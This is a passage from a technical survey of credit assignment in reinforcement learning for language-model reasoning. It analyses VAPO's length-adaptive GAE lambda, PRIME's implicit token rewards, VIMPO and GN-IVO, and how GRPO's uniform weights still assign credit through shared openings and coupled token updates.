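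In one of the paper's ablations (runs with one component removed), VC-PPO without separate lambdas scored 29.4% on AIME and 46.9% on the science questions, exactly the scores of the run with λ = 1 for the policy. The ablation probably used λ = 1 for both networks. If so, it shows how much λ = 1 for the policy lowers the scores, and the paper doesn't test how a fading reward affects the critic.

### A lambda that grows with the answer

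A fixed λ of 0.95 treats an answer of 200 tokens and one of 20,000 alike. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, instead set the policy's λ separately for each answer, according to its length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

The coefficients in GAE, 1 + λ + λ² + …, add up to about 1/(1 − λ). Setting λ = 1 − 1/(αl), where l is the answer's length in tokens, makes this sum αl, so the estimate's horizon is a fixed fraction α of the answer. VAPO uses α = 0.05, which gives λ = 0.95 for an answer of 400 tokens and λ = 0.998 for one of 10,000 tokens.

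The reward's coefficient in the weight on the first token is about λ to the power l:

(1 − 1/(αl))^l ≈ e^(−1/α)

The length cancels, so with α = 0.05 the coefficient is e⁻²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹, for any long answer. The table shows how the coefficient changes over an answer of 10,000 tokens.

| Tokens before the end | Reward's coefficient, fixed λ = 0.95 | Reward's coefficient, VAPO |
|---|---|---|
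| 100 | 0.006 | 0.82 |
| 500 | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 0.37 |
| 2,300 | below 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0.01 |
| 5,000 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.00005 |
| 10,000 | below 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

VAPO carries the reward much further back than a fixed λ does, but the reward's coefficient exceeds 1% only in the last 23% of the answer. Over the first three quarters, PPO's token weights depend almost entirely on the critic. Each token in that stretch gets credit for the change in the critic's prediction over roughly the next twentieth of the answer.

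This demands a lot of the critic. VAPO's critic learns with λ = 1, like the flat critics that Li and colleagues measured. If it were equally flat, the PPO weights on the first three quarters of an answer would be close to zero, whether the answer was right or wrong. Yue and colleagues don't compare their critic's predictions with rollouts, so we can't tell from their results how flat it was.

VAPO also gives early tokens credit without the critic, by adding an imitation loss with a coefficient of 0.1 on the correct solutions the policy has just written. VAPO averages this loss over the tokens of correct solutions only, while it averages the PPO loss over all tokens. If a fifth of the tokens in a batch belong to correct solutions, the imitation loss therefore adds 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 to the weight on each of those tokens.

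On fresh solutions, this has the same form as the simplest policy gradient in the first section, and the first token receives the full final reward. Much of what the model learns from VAPO about the beginnings of long answers may come from this uniform weight.

### What VAPO gained, and from where

VAPO scored 60.4% on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-32B, and three repeated runs all peaked between 60 and 61. Its main critic-free competitor was DAPO, a refinement of GRPO by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, which scored 50%. The two teams overlapped heavily. Yue and colleagues removed each of VAPO's seven changes to PPO in turn:

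| Version | AIME 2024 | What the missing change does |
|---|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 | |
| Without critic pretraining | 11 | Corrects the critic's starting point |
| Without decoupled GAE | 33 | Trains the critic with λ = 1 |
| Without length-adaptive λ | 45 | Sets how far the policy's weights rest on the critic |
| Without the higher clipping limit | 46 | Lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster |
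| Without token-level loss | 53 | Counts every token equally, so long answers count for more |
| Without imitation loss | 54 | Reinforces all tokens of correct solutions |
| Without group sampling | 55 | Samples 16 answers to each of 512 problems, not one answer to each of 8,192 |
| DAPO | 50 | |
| DeepSeek's GRPO run on the same base model | 47 | |
| Plain PPO | 5 | |

Critic pretraining, decoupled GAE and the length-adaptive λ change the critic or how its predictions are used, and the three largest drops came from removing one of these. The other four changes would work without a critic. The seven drops add up to 123 points, more than twice the 55-point gap between VAPO and plain PPO, so the changes depend on one another, and the drop from removing one does not measure its share of the gain.

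The large drops also don't measure how much a critic helps compared with having none. Removing the pretraining leaves a broken critic in place, which can do far more harm than a group baseline. Without the length-adaptive λ, VAPO fell to 45, below DAPO, even though its critic still had both other repairs.

VAPO took the higher clipping limit and the token-level loss from DAPO, and both methods sample several answers to each problem, so these features can't explain the 10-point gap between them. The imitation loss can explain at least part of the gap, because only VAPO used it. Without it, VAPO scored 54. If the imitation loss would have helped DAPO as much as it helped VAPO, only 4 of the 10 points are left for the critic, a little more than one problem on a 30-problem exam. If it would not have helped DAPO at all, the critic could account for all 10. These limits are rough, because VAPO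 took only two of DAPO's four techniques.

The critic could also improve results without improving credit assignment. Even if it predicted only how hard each problem was, it would reduce the noise, and with λ below 1 it would also shrink the weights on early tokens. The most useful missing experiment would replace VAPO's critic with a group baseline and leave everything else unchanged. Comparing the critic's predictions with the results of rollouts from the middle of solutions, as the VinePPO paper does, would then show whether the right steps were getting the credit.

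### Objections to VAPO

Two theoretical papers from 2025, neither with experiments, share the title *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*. In the earlier one, Shao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ask, among other things, whether the formula for λ is optimal and how sensitive the results are to α. Sensitivity is a concern because the reward's coefficient at the first token rises steeply with α, from 2 × 10⁻⁹ at α = 0.05 to about 0.007 at 0.2 and 0.37 at 1. Yue and colleagues give results only for 0.05, so their ablation compares a fixed λ with one adaptive setting and does not show whether a larger α, which passes more of the reward to early tokens, would have done better.

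Shao and Cheng (2025) argue that neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, whereas a single mistake in a chain of reasoning can destroy its chance of success. A critic may therefore smooth out the sharp drops in value that matter most. This was a conjecture at the time, but measurements by Li and colleagues (2026) support it for ordinary PPO critics.

They also object that early in a long answer, the critic's predictions for neighbouring states differ by tiny, noisy amounts. Most tokens change the chance of success very little, so the differences should be small, but the critic's errors become a problem when they are as large as the true changes. VAPO reduces this problem somewhat by comparing predictions hundreds of tokens apart in a long answer.

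In VAPO, the weight on the first token of a 100,000-token answer depends on the critic just as heavily as in a 10,000-token answer. λ moves closer to 1 as answers get longer, but only as fast as the number of tokens grows, so the two effects cancel. Shao and Cheng are therefore too generous to VAPO when they write that, in very long answers, λ approaches 1 and the weights come to resemble ones based on the observed reward.

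Shao and Cheng also object that a change in the overall chance of success is too blunt a signal because it can't explain why one step is better than another, but a policy gradient doesn't need that explanation. If the critic's values were accurate, a crucial deduction would get a large weight and a change of style a weight near zero. The bluntness comes from the critic's errors rather than from the definition of value. They are right that the final reward doesn't distinguish an efficient solution from a rambling one, but that is equally true of GRPO or any other method trained on the same reward.

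*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues against critics more generally, on the grounds that reasoning models often revise or contradict what they wrote earlier, which makes the final reward harder to predict from a partial answer. Revision does make the reward of a single rollout harder to predict, but a critic estimates the value, which is the average reward over all the ways the model might continue, including its corrections. If the model usually corrects a mistake, that mistake hardly lowers the value. Frequent revision therefore reduces the maximum explained variance a critic can reach, but the critic can still be accurate. The DeepSeek team also found PPO considerably worse than GRPO on MATH, but they ran PPO with λ = 0.95, the setting that had failed in the VC-PPO experiments.

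### PPO with lambda 1

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided the collapse more simply, by setting λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic. The critic started from the base language model with a random output layer, but because it served only as a baseline, its early errors could add noise but no bias.

With λ = 0.95, the length of their model's answers collapsed and the reward rose much more slowly. Their critic was not initialized from a reward model, so a collapse can happen without a badly matched one. A badly matched reward model is one of several sources of error, and a lower λ lets any of them affect the policy's gradient.

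Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, found λ = 1 clearly worse than 0.95 for the policy. Two differences in setup may explain the conflicting results. Hu and colleagues appear to have changed λ for both networks at once, so their run at 0.95 also weakened the critic's training. They also used 8,192 solutions in every policy update (64 answers to each of 128 problems), while VAPO used 512. A batch 16 times as large averages out more of the noise, so Hu and colleagues had less to gain from a low λ. A later section covers a matched comparison of bootstrapping at different batch sizes.

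Open-Reasoner-Zero, which uses PPO with λ = 1, scored 48.1% on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-32B. That is about as well as DAPO, a good critic-free method, whose released model scored 48.3% in Hu and colleagues' own test. Li and colleagues found a similar near-tie in 2026 with newer models, as one would expect from a flat critic. Averaged over seven mathematics tests, PPO with λ = 1 scored 37.6% and GRPO scored 39.3% with a 4-billion-parameter model. With an 8-billion-parameter model, PPO scored 48.5% and GRPO scored 47.9%.

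Hu and colleagues nevertheless argue that their critic helped with credit assignment. In a comparison at 7 billion parameters, their PPO run stayed stable, but their GRPO run broke down after about 240 steps. Its reward became unstable, and nearly all its answers became repetitive text that ran to the length limit. They found that the critic had learned to give repetitive text low values, and they report that PPO's weights on such text were more negative than GRPO's.

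The critic could plausibly have recognised repetition. A model stuck in a loop rarely reaches an answer, so repetition is an obvious sign of failure. It is much easier to spot than the best of five sensible next steps, a task on which VinePPO's tests found a critic close to chance. It is harder to explain why the weights were more negative. Suppose the model solves a problem 60% of the time, but only 5% of the time once it has started to repeat itself. If the critic correctly predicts 0.05 inside the loop, a failed answer gets a weight of −0.05 there and a rare success gets +0.95, so the average weight is zero. A group baseline of 0.60 gives weights of −0.60 and +0.40, which average −0.55.

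So at λ = 1, a low prediction inside a loop makes the weights there less negative. With a critic, the penalty falls mainly on the tokens that lead into the loop, where the prediction is still high. Hu and colleagues also normalise the weights across each batch, and the resulting shift and rescaling may explain part of their result. Another possibility is that loops were most common on hard problems, where the group mean is close to zero and a critic's prediction, though low, can still be too high.

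The critic could also have kept the PPO run stable just by reducing noise, even if it didn't improve which tokens were penalised. DAPO, which uses a group baseline instead of a critic, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to a similar score, so a group baseline doesn't always lead to this kind of breakdown.

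## PRIME and token rewards learned from final answers

VAPO relies on a better critic to distinguish between parts of a solution. PRIME, introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), instead gives every token its own reward. It learns these rewards from the final-answer grades that training already produces, which avoids the computation needed to label steps with rollouts. With eight continuations per step, labelling a ten-step solution takes 80 continuations.

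### A reward model built from two language models

The reward comes from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. An ordinary reward model has an output layer that produces a score. Theirs compares the probabilities that two language models give to the same text. The reference model, π_ref, stays fixed, while the other, π_φ, typically starts as a copy of it and is the one that learns. The score of a complete solution y is

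r(y) = β log [ π_φ(y) / π_ref(y) ]

with β = 0.05 in their experiments and in PRIME. In the version that PRIME uses, a logistic function σ turns this score into a predicted probability that the answer is right. Training then minimises −log σ(r) for right solutions and −log(1 − σ(r)) for wrong ones.

Because of the logarithm, the score is a sum over tokens, and each token's share serves as its reward:

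rₜ = β log [ π_φ(yₜ | earlier text) / π_ref(yₜ | earlier text) ]

If π_φ gives a token a probability of 0.60 and π_ref gives it 0.30, the token's reward is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. This is an *implicit process reward*, because the model is trained without labels for tokens or steps.

### What the proposition guarantees

Let qₜ be the sum of the first t token rewards. Yuan, Li and colleagues prove that

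qₜ = β log E[ exp( r(y) / β ) ]

where the expectation covers all the ways the reference model might finish the solution. The proof is short. By definition, exp(r(y)/β) is the ratio π_φ(y)/π_ref(y). Averaging it over the reference model's continuations cancels their π_ref probabilities, and their π_φ probabilities sum to 1. What remains is the ratio for the partial text.

Yuan, Li and colleagues describe qₜ as an exact expectation of the outcome reward. This description is too strong if readers take qₜ to be the true chance of success. The proof assumes only that both models are language models whose probabilities sum to 1, so it would hold even if π_φ had learned from random labels. The reward in the formula is the model's own score r(y), which may disagree with the checker. The continuations come from the reference model, which may differ from the current policy.

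The average is also exponential, so with a small β it depends mostly on the best continuations. If half the continuations score 0 and half score −1, the ordinary average is −0.5, but qₜ is about −0.03.

With ideal training, the token rewards would still have a clear meaning. Suppose π_φ learns from unlimited solutions written by the reference model. Its loss is lowest when it gives wrong solutions no probability and scales up all right ones by the same factor. It then generates text as the reference model would if we kept only its successes, and Bayes' rule gives

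rₜ = β log [ V(sₜ₊₁) / V(sₜ) ]

where V is the reference model's chance of success. So an ideal token reward follows real changes in that chance, on a logarithmic scale. A fall from 0.40 to 0.04 costs 0.115, while an equally large fall from 0.90 to 0.54 costs only 0.026.

### How PRIME turns ratios into weights

PRIME starts with three copies of one model, which serve as the policy, the reward model and the reference, so all token rewards are zero at first. In each round, the policy generates four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program grades them. PRIME discards problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy, computes the token rewards, and updates the reward model on the same solutions and grades. It then updates the policy with the clipped PPO objective.

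Without discounting, the weight on a token is

Âₜ = Σₛ≥ₜ (rₛ − b) + (R − R̄)

Here b is the average token reward in the other solutions to the problem, and R̄ is their average outcome reward, so both parts use a leave-one-out baseline.

The table applies this to the four-step solution from the first section, with an ideal reward model. It treats each step as one action, leaves out b, and assumes that one of the three other solutions is right.

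| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, before and after | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.88 | 0.88, 1 |
| Probability ratio | 1.00 | 2.25 | 0.98 | 1.14 |
| Reward | 0 | +0.041 | −0.001 | +0.006 |
| Sum of rewards from here on | +0.046 | +0.046 | +0.005 | +0.006 |
| Outcome part | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| Total weight | +0.71 | +0.71 | +0.67 | +0.67 |

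Step 2 stands out in the rewards, but step 1, which achieved nothing, gets the same weight because its sum includes step 2's reward.

This happens with any reward model. The rewards from token t onward equal the whole score minus the part already earned:

Σₛ≥ₜ rₛ = r(y) − qₜ₋₁

The partial sum qₜ₋₁ depends only on the text before the token, so it is a baseline that drops out of the expected gradient. Before clipping, PRIME therefore trains the policy on average to raise R + r(y), apart from a length term from b. Both R and r(y) are single numbers for the whole solution. How r(y) is divided among the tokens affects the noise in an update, but not which tokens gain probability on average.

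The length term arises because PRIME subtracts b once for every remaining token. This penalizes longer solutions when the other solutions' token rewards are positive on average and favors them when the average is negative.

Cui and colleagues also describe their rewards as potential-based shaping, a technique that rewards each action with the change in a function of the state. This leaves the best policy unchanged if the function has the same value at the end of every solution. In PRIME the final value is r(y), which varies between solutions, so the best policy may change unless r(y) depends only on whether the answer is right.

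A solution with a spuriously high score can therefore gain weight as a whole. PURE, another method for process rewards, limits this problem by not summing rewards. According to Wang and colleagues, every step up to and including the worst one gets the solution's lowest reward as its return, and later steps contribute nothing.

### What PRIME gained

The main experiment began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B after supervised training on 230,000 worked solutions. Cui and colleagues then trained it for 240 steps with several algorithms, with and without PRIME. The scores are averages over seven mathematics and programming benchmarks. The model scored 28.8 before reinforcement learning.

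| Algorithm | Outcome reward only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| REINFORCE (no baseline) | 36.0 | 37.8 |

All four algorithms improved, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the whole effect. PRIME with RLOO reached the training reward of plain RLOO in 40% of the steps. Each step took 680 seconds instead of plain RLOO's 531, so PRIME reached that reward in about half the time. It still led by 3.7 points in a run of 800 steps and by about 4.4 points with 16 solutions per problem.

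PRIME was also much faster than VinePPO, which samples new continuations at every step boundary. In 96 training steps with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, PRIME reached 18.8% on a mathematics test in 1.2 hours. VinePPO reached 18.4% in 13.9 hours.

Another team later measured smaller gains. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, trained four models on PRIME's published data. Across five mathematics benchmarks, PRIME averaged 15.2 against GRPO's 14.5 with Qwen3-0.6B, and 34.4 against 33.5 with Qwen3-8B. It scored below GRPO with both Llama models, at 3.9 against 4.2 and 9.2 against 9.8.

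Cui and colleagues also tested whether the reward model has to keep learning. They trained a separate one on 500,000 additional solutions and either froze it or updated it along with the policy. The frozen model was highly accurate at first at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but it got worse as the policy changed. Updating it led to better results, and a reward model that started as a plain copy of the policy did best.

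This is good evidence for online updates, but it concerns the score of the whole solution, r(y), which Cui and colleagues used to measure accuracy. Enlarging the reward model made little difference. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, reward models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to average scores of 32.0, 32.6 and 31.8.

### Using the same model as a critic

The partial sum qₜ can also serve as a critic's prediction. Cui and colleagues compared this use with an ordinary critic and with PRIME's rewards, again after 240 steps:

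| Weight on token t | Average score |
|---|---|
| R | 36.0 |
| R − V̂(sₜ), with an ordinary critic | 35.8 |
| R − qₜ₋₁, with the reward model as critic | 36.6 |
| R + Σₛ≥ₜ rₛ, with the reward model's token rewards | 37.8 |

They conclude that such a model works better as a source of rewards than as a critic. But the sum in the last row equals r(y) − qₜ₋₁, so the weight in that row is the weight in the row above plus r(y), which is the same for every token. Better credit within a solution therefore can't explain the difference of 1.2 points. If the difference is more than chance, it comes from adding a learned score for the whole solution.

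Such a score could help even though the checker already marks each solution right or wrong. It gives different weights to two right solutions, and may favour a typical derivation over a lucky guess. It also enlarges the gap between right and wrong solutions, which changes the size of the updates. One could test this by adding r(y) to the outcome reward as a single number and leaving out the token rewards.

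### Chance of success or familiar wording

Even if the token rewards cancel on average in PRIME, what they track matters because other methods can use them directly. An ideal reward model π_φ would track the chance of success, and sampling from it would produce only right answers. Real reward models are far from ideal. When Yuan, Li and colleagues used their trained reward model to solve MATH problems, its accuracy was 28.6%, down from 45.2% before training.

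Gao and colleagues point out that the training loss for a solution depends only on the sum of its token rewards, so moving reward from the decisive step to the closing phrase leaves the loss unchanged. In principle, other solutions with the same beginning could determine how the reward should be divided among the tokens, but PRIME samples only four solutions per problem, and they soon diverge.

How the network divides the reward among tokens depends largely on how it generalises from similar text. If a phrase such as "as required" is more common in correct solutions, it may earn a reward even where the result is already certain.

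Log-ratio reward models of this type seem to be sensitive to wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained them and ordinary reward models on the same preference data, using six language models. The log-ratio models were usually worse at ranking paraphrased or translated answers. According to the paper's analysis, this is because raising the score of one answer can leave the score of a differently worded equivalent unchanged, or even lower it. On new subjects (mathematics and code), the log-ratio models did as well or better, so they had learned more than surface cues.

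These tests used whole answers. PRIME also retrains its reward model on the policy's latest text, which should make paraphrase less of a problem.

In *Free Process Rewards*, Yuan, Li and colleagues used reward models to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem. The three models that wrote the solutions averaged 39.1% without selection, and the best implicit reward model raised this to 50.4%. Choosing only by the probabilities of the reference model, an existing chat model, gave 45.8% with no training on right and wrong solutions. This suggests that favoring generally plausible text can produce more than half of the gain.

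Gao and colleagues tested whether these reward models can find a mistake inside a solution. They compared the original training method with their own, IPVRM, which trains the average token reward of every partial solution to predict the final result, the same target as a critic at λ = 1. The table gives accuracy at selecting solutions, then the F1 score, out of 100, for locating errors on the ProcessBench benchmark.

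| Base model | Selecting, original | Selecting, IPVRM | Locating errors, original | Locating errors, IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.1 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.4 | 8.6 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 20.7 | 30.0 | 38.3 |

With three of the four models, the two methods selected solutions almost equally well, but IPVRM located errors better with all four. Scoring whole solutions well is therefore weak evidence that a method scores their parts correctly. The benchmark's solutions were formatted differently from the training data, which may have made the original method look worse than it would on the policy's own text.

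Gao and colleagues also compared token scores with rollouts, though only for IPVRM. They stopped solutions at random points, took the five most likely next tokens, and completed the solution once from each. Across 2,500 such branches, the change in score from that token had a correlation of only 0.02 with whether the completion succeeded.

That correlation is indistinguishable from zero, since the standard error is also about 0.02, but even a perfect score would have had a low correlation. If the true effects of tokens have a standard deviation of 0.05 and a third of solutions succeed, the highest possible correlation is about 0.1. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the highest possible correlation is about 0.02, and the test could not distinguish a perfect score from a useless one. Several rollouts per branch, at points where the choice of token matters, would be more informative.

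Better scores for partial solutions seemed to help training. With Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO alone averaged 14.5. Adding token-level advantages from the original reward model lowered the average to 13.3, while using those from IPVRM instead raised it to 16.3. Part of IPVRM's gain came from a separate change that balances right and wrong solutions during online updates. In a related comparison, the new target added 0.7 points and the balancing added another 1.3.

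The choice of reference model can also distort the token rewards. PRIME's default reference is the model from before reinforcement learning, while its reward model learns from the current policy's solutions. Even an ideal π_φ would therefore reflect how the policy has changed since training began, and tokens that the policy has become more likely to produce would get a bonus for that reason alone. Using the current policy as the reference removes this bonus. Cui and colleagues found similar training rewards with both choices, whereas Gao and colleagues got better results with the current policy in their own method.

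### VIMPO and GN-IVO

Two methods from 2026 drop the reward model and compare the policy itself with a reference. Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, define

dₜ = β log [ π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ) ] − β KL(sₜ)

where KL(sₜ) is the average log-ratio over all next tokens in that state. One part of the loss pushes the sum of dₜ over a solution towards R − r̄, the reward minus the group mean. The other part is a PPO update that uses dₜ, after normalisation, as the weight on token t.

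In theory, dₜ equals the advantage once the policy is optimal for an objective that penalises distance from the reference. Before that point, it mainly reflects how training has changed the policy. The final reward enters only through the sum, and the gradient of that part has the same coefficient on every token. The PPO part then strengthens tokens that the policy already favours more than the reference does, which could amplify early mistakes as well as good credit.

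With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, VIMPO averaged 39.5 on four mathematics benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 37.4. When Kang and colleagues flipped a quarter of the rewards at random, VIMPO scored 35.9 after 200 steps and GRPO scored 32.2. They ran each setting once and did not compare VIMPO with PPO or VAPO.

Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) introduce GN-IVO in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*. The method cuts a group of solutions at a randomly chosen step, then raises the probability of beginnings that led to high rewards relative to the others in the group. They prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this recovers each beginning's value up to a constant, with value defined in the same exponential sense as qₜ.

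In a single update, however, every token before the cut gets the same weight. Earlier tokens fall before the cut more often, so they get more weight overall, regardless of what they contributed. Distinguishing a good step from a bad one still depends on averaging over many solutions, as in GRPO.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GN-IVO scored higher than GRPO on all five mathematics benchmarks when each model gave one answer per problem. Some of the margins are small, such as the lead on AIME 2024 (30.0% against 26.6%), which is one problem out of 30.

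### Invalid steps that reach the right answer

Suppose the problem is to find x², given 2x + 6 = 0. The model drops a sign, writes x = 3 and answers 9, which is correct. The chance of success was close to 1 both before and after the mistake, so the true advantage of the invalid step is about zero. A perfect critic, unlimited rollouts and an ideal implicit reward model would all give this result. Training on final answers therefore does not favor x = −3 over x = 3.

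*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes process reward models, which should judge whether the current step is correct, from value models, which estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. Labels made from rollouts measure that chance, even when developers use them to train a process reward model.

Penalising every incorrect step could also discourage useful exploration. Cui and colleagues note that a wrong attempt can help a model reach the answer by ruling out a line of search. A long solution may contain many such attempts. A training method would need labels that distinguish errors the model later recognises from those that remain part of the final argument.

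Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared training on final answers alone with training on steps, using grade-school problems, in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022). Both methods led to about the same rate of wrong answers, but the researchers needed feedback on the steps, or a learned reward model that imitated it, to get few reasoning errors. The mathematics scores for PRIME, VIMPO and GN-IVO count only right final answers, so they can rise even if the share of right-answer solutions that contain an invalid step does not fall.

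## GRPO and the uneven effect of a uniform weight

GRPO gives every token of a solution the same weight. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that GRPO therefore assigns credit between solutions but not within a solution.

The theorem is correct about the weights. But all tokens in a batch change the same parameters, so a token's probability also depends on the weights of other tokens, including those in other solutions.

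### Solutions that begin alike

The effect is easiest to see when several solutions start with the same tokens, because the gradients on those tokens are identical and their weights add up. Suppose two of six solutions are right. Before division by σ, each right solution has weight 2/3 and each wrong one −1/3. If both right solutions and one wrong one share an opening, the opening's total weight is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. This is three times the difference between the success rate after this opening, 2/3, and the success rate of the whole group, 1/3.

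Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that this always holds. Each token in a shared opening is in effect scored by the mean reward of the solutions that share it. This is a Monte Carlo estimate like VinePPO's, but it needs no extra sampling. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with groups of six, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no shared opening. An opening may be only a few words long, but the proportion of tokens in shared openings rose sharply as training went on.

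Sullivan and Koller see a flaw in this hidden scoring. In their example, three of six solutions share an opening and earn rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. The average reward is 0.33 for solutions with the shared opening and 0.42 for the whole group, so GRPO makes the opening less likely, even though the best solution starts with it. This seems right as credit assignment, because the opening did lead to below-average results. The best solution succeeded because of its later tokens, which get a positive weight.

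Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's loss by the number of solutions that share it. This favours exploration, but it also changes the expected gradient. With a Qwen-based model, λ-GRPO averaged 55.8% accuracy on five benchmarks against GRPO's 48.4% in one setting, and 57.4% against 53.9% in another. The first comparison overstates the variant's advantage, since that GRPO run ended below the untrained model's 51.8%.

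### How one token moves another

Long solutions soon diverge and then share no states. In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the remaining tokens. They computed the log-probability of every token in a batch before and after a single GRPO update, and counted a token as boosted or suppressed if its log-probability rose or fell by more than one millionth.

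The probabilities of nearly half the tokens moved in the opposite direction to the sign of their solution's weight. Right and wrong solutions had very similar proportions of boosted and suppressed tokens, and the changes were similar in size. Cheng and colleagues call this *token flipping* and found it in three Qwen models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. It largely disappeared when they trained only on right solutions.

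A short derivation shows how a token can move the wrong way. Let gⱼ be the gradient of token j's log-probability and Aⱼ its weight. A plain gradient step of size η on a batch of N tokens changes the parameters by (η/N) Σₖ Aₖgₖ. To first order, the log-probability of token j changes by the inner product of gⱼ with that step:

Δ log pⱼ ≈ (η/N) [ Aⱼ‖gⱼ‖² + Σₖ≠ⱼ Aₖ (gⱼ · gₖ) ]

The first term always has the sign of the token's own weight. The second term collects the influence of every other token in the batch and can have either sign.

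To find out which tokens influence one another, Cheng and colleagues considered only the output layer, which turns the model's internal vector h at each position into next-token probabilities π. With eⱼ for the vector that has a 1 at the chosen token and 0 elsewhere, the inner product becomes

gⱼ · gₖ ≈ (hⱼ · hₖ) × (eⱼ − πⱼ) · (eₖ − πₖ)

If both positions contain the same token, with probabilities p and q, the second factor is at least (1 − p)(1 − q). This lower bound is 0.0001 when both probabilities are 0.99, and 0.25 when both are 0.5. Two uses of "suppose" can therefore affect each other strongly if both were uncertain, but hardly at all if both were almost certain.

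When the two tokens differ, the factor is usually near zero, because each position gives little probability to the other's token. An important exception occurs when two solutions reach the same state and choose different tokens. If those are the only possible tokens and each has probability 0.5, the factor is −0.5, and raising one token's probability lowers the other's.

Cheng and colleagues tested this by leaving selected tokens out of an update and measuring how a given token's probability changed. Random tokens raised that probability in about 50% of cases, as expected by chance. Tokens that were identical to the given token and that the model had predicted with low confidence raised it in 75%. Tokens that met only one of these conditions raised it in 66% or 43% of cases, depending on the condition.

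This is good evidence for the coupling, but the test used plain gradient descent with a large step. Training normally uses the Adam optimiser, whose first step depends almost entirely on the signs of the gradients. The output layer is also only a rough guide to the whole model. Updating it alone moved about 70% of tokens in the same direction as a full update, compared with around 50% by chance.

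### What cancels and what survives

Token flipping alone doesn't show that the right tokens gain probability. If the influence of other tokens were random and much larger than a token's own term, about half the tokens would still flip. Cheng and colleagues propose that this influence is systematic. In their account, pushes on text common to right and wrong solutions cancel, while pushes on text specific to right solutions add up.

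An exact identity from Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, helps to show why. Before clipping and without any division by length, GRPO's update for one problem is

σ × (average gradient of the right solutions − average gradient of the wrong solutions)

Anything that contributes equally to both averages cancels. Equivalently, the net effect of the update on a feature of the text is proportional to the covariance, across the group, between each solution's weight and how much of that feature it contains.

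For four solutions, two right and two wrong, σ is 0.5, so each right solution has a weight of +1 and each wrong one −1. The table shows the total weight on each piece of text, assuming its occurrences fully influence one another.

| Text | Found in | Net weight, GRPO | Net weight, right solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening phrase | All four | 0 | +2 |
| Useful substitution | Both right | +2 | +2 |
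| Numbered steps | Both right, one wrong | +1 | +2 |
| Sign error | One wrong | −1 | 0 |

Training on correct solutions alone strengthens the opening phrase as much as the substitution. Cheng and colleagues compared real updates starting from the same model and batch. The update on correct solutions alone mostly boosted formatting and template tokens, while the full GRPO update shifted towards nouns, verbs and conjunctions.

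The third row shows the filter's weakness. It rewards text that correlates with success, whether or not the text helped. Suppose the model numbers its steps half the time, regardless of whether its solution is right. In a group with two right and two wrong solutions, numbering gets a nonzero net weight 62.5% of the time. These chance weights average out over many groups, but any single update contains many of them.

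This explains how GRPO can work with uniform weights. The first section showed that a constant baseline leaves the expected gradient correct, so the updates from useless steps must cancel over enough solutions. Coupling lets some of them cancel within a single batch, between states that are similar but not identical.

### Checking the boosted tokens with rollouts

To test whether boosted tokens help, Cheng and colleagues sampled 256 continuations from just before a token and 256 from just after it. They divided the difference in success rate by 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, because continuations from the earlier state already choose that token some of the time. This gives the difference in success rate between the token and its alternatives, which is larger than the advantage defined in the first section.

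Boosted tokens had a higher average value than suppressed ones in both correct and incorrect solutions. The gap was only on the order of 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of success.

We should expect a small average gap when most tokens don't matter. Suppose 1% of tokens raise the chance of success by 0.10, another 1% lower it by 0.10, and the rest have no effect. If an update boosted half of all tokens, including every helpful one and no harmful one, the gap would be 0.004. A gap of 0.001 would mean that the update treated about 62% of the important tokens correctly, compared with 50% by chance. On these assumptions, the hidden credit is real but weak in a single step. Repeated updates on the same batch widened the gap.

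Noise makes a gap this small hard to measure. For a state with a 50% chance of success, the standard error of one token's estimate is about 0.044 before the division by 1 − p. Distinguishing a gap of 0.001 from zero at two standard errors would take roughly 16,000 tokens in each group. The direction of the result, which is consistent across several comparisons, is therefore more convincing than its exact size.

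The gap also varied in ways the hypothesis predicts. It grew as the batch went from 16 problems to 96, and as the number of solutions per problem rose to eight. It shrank, and sometimes became negative, when nearly all solutions in the batch were right or nearly all were wrong, which left little to cancel against.

It also depended on *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

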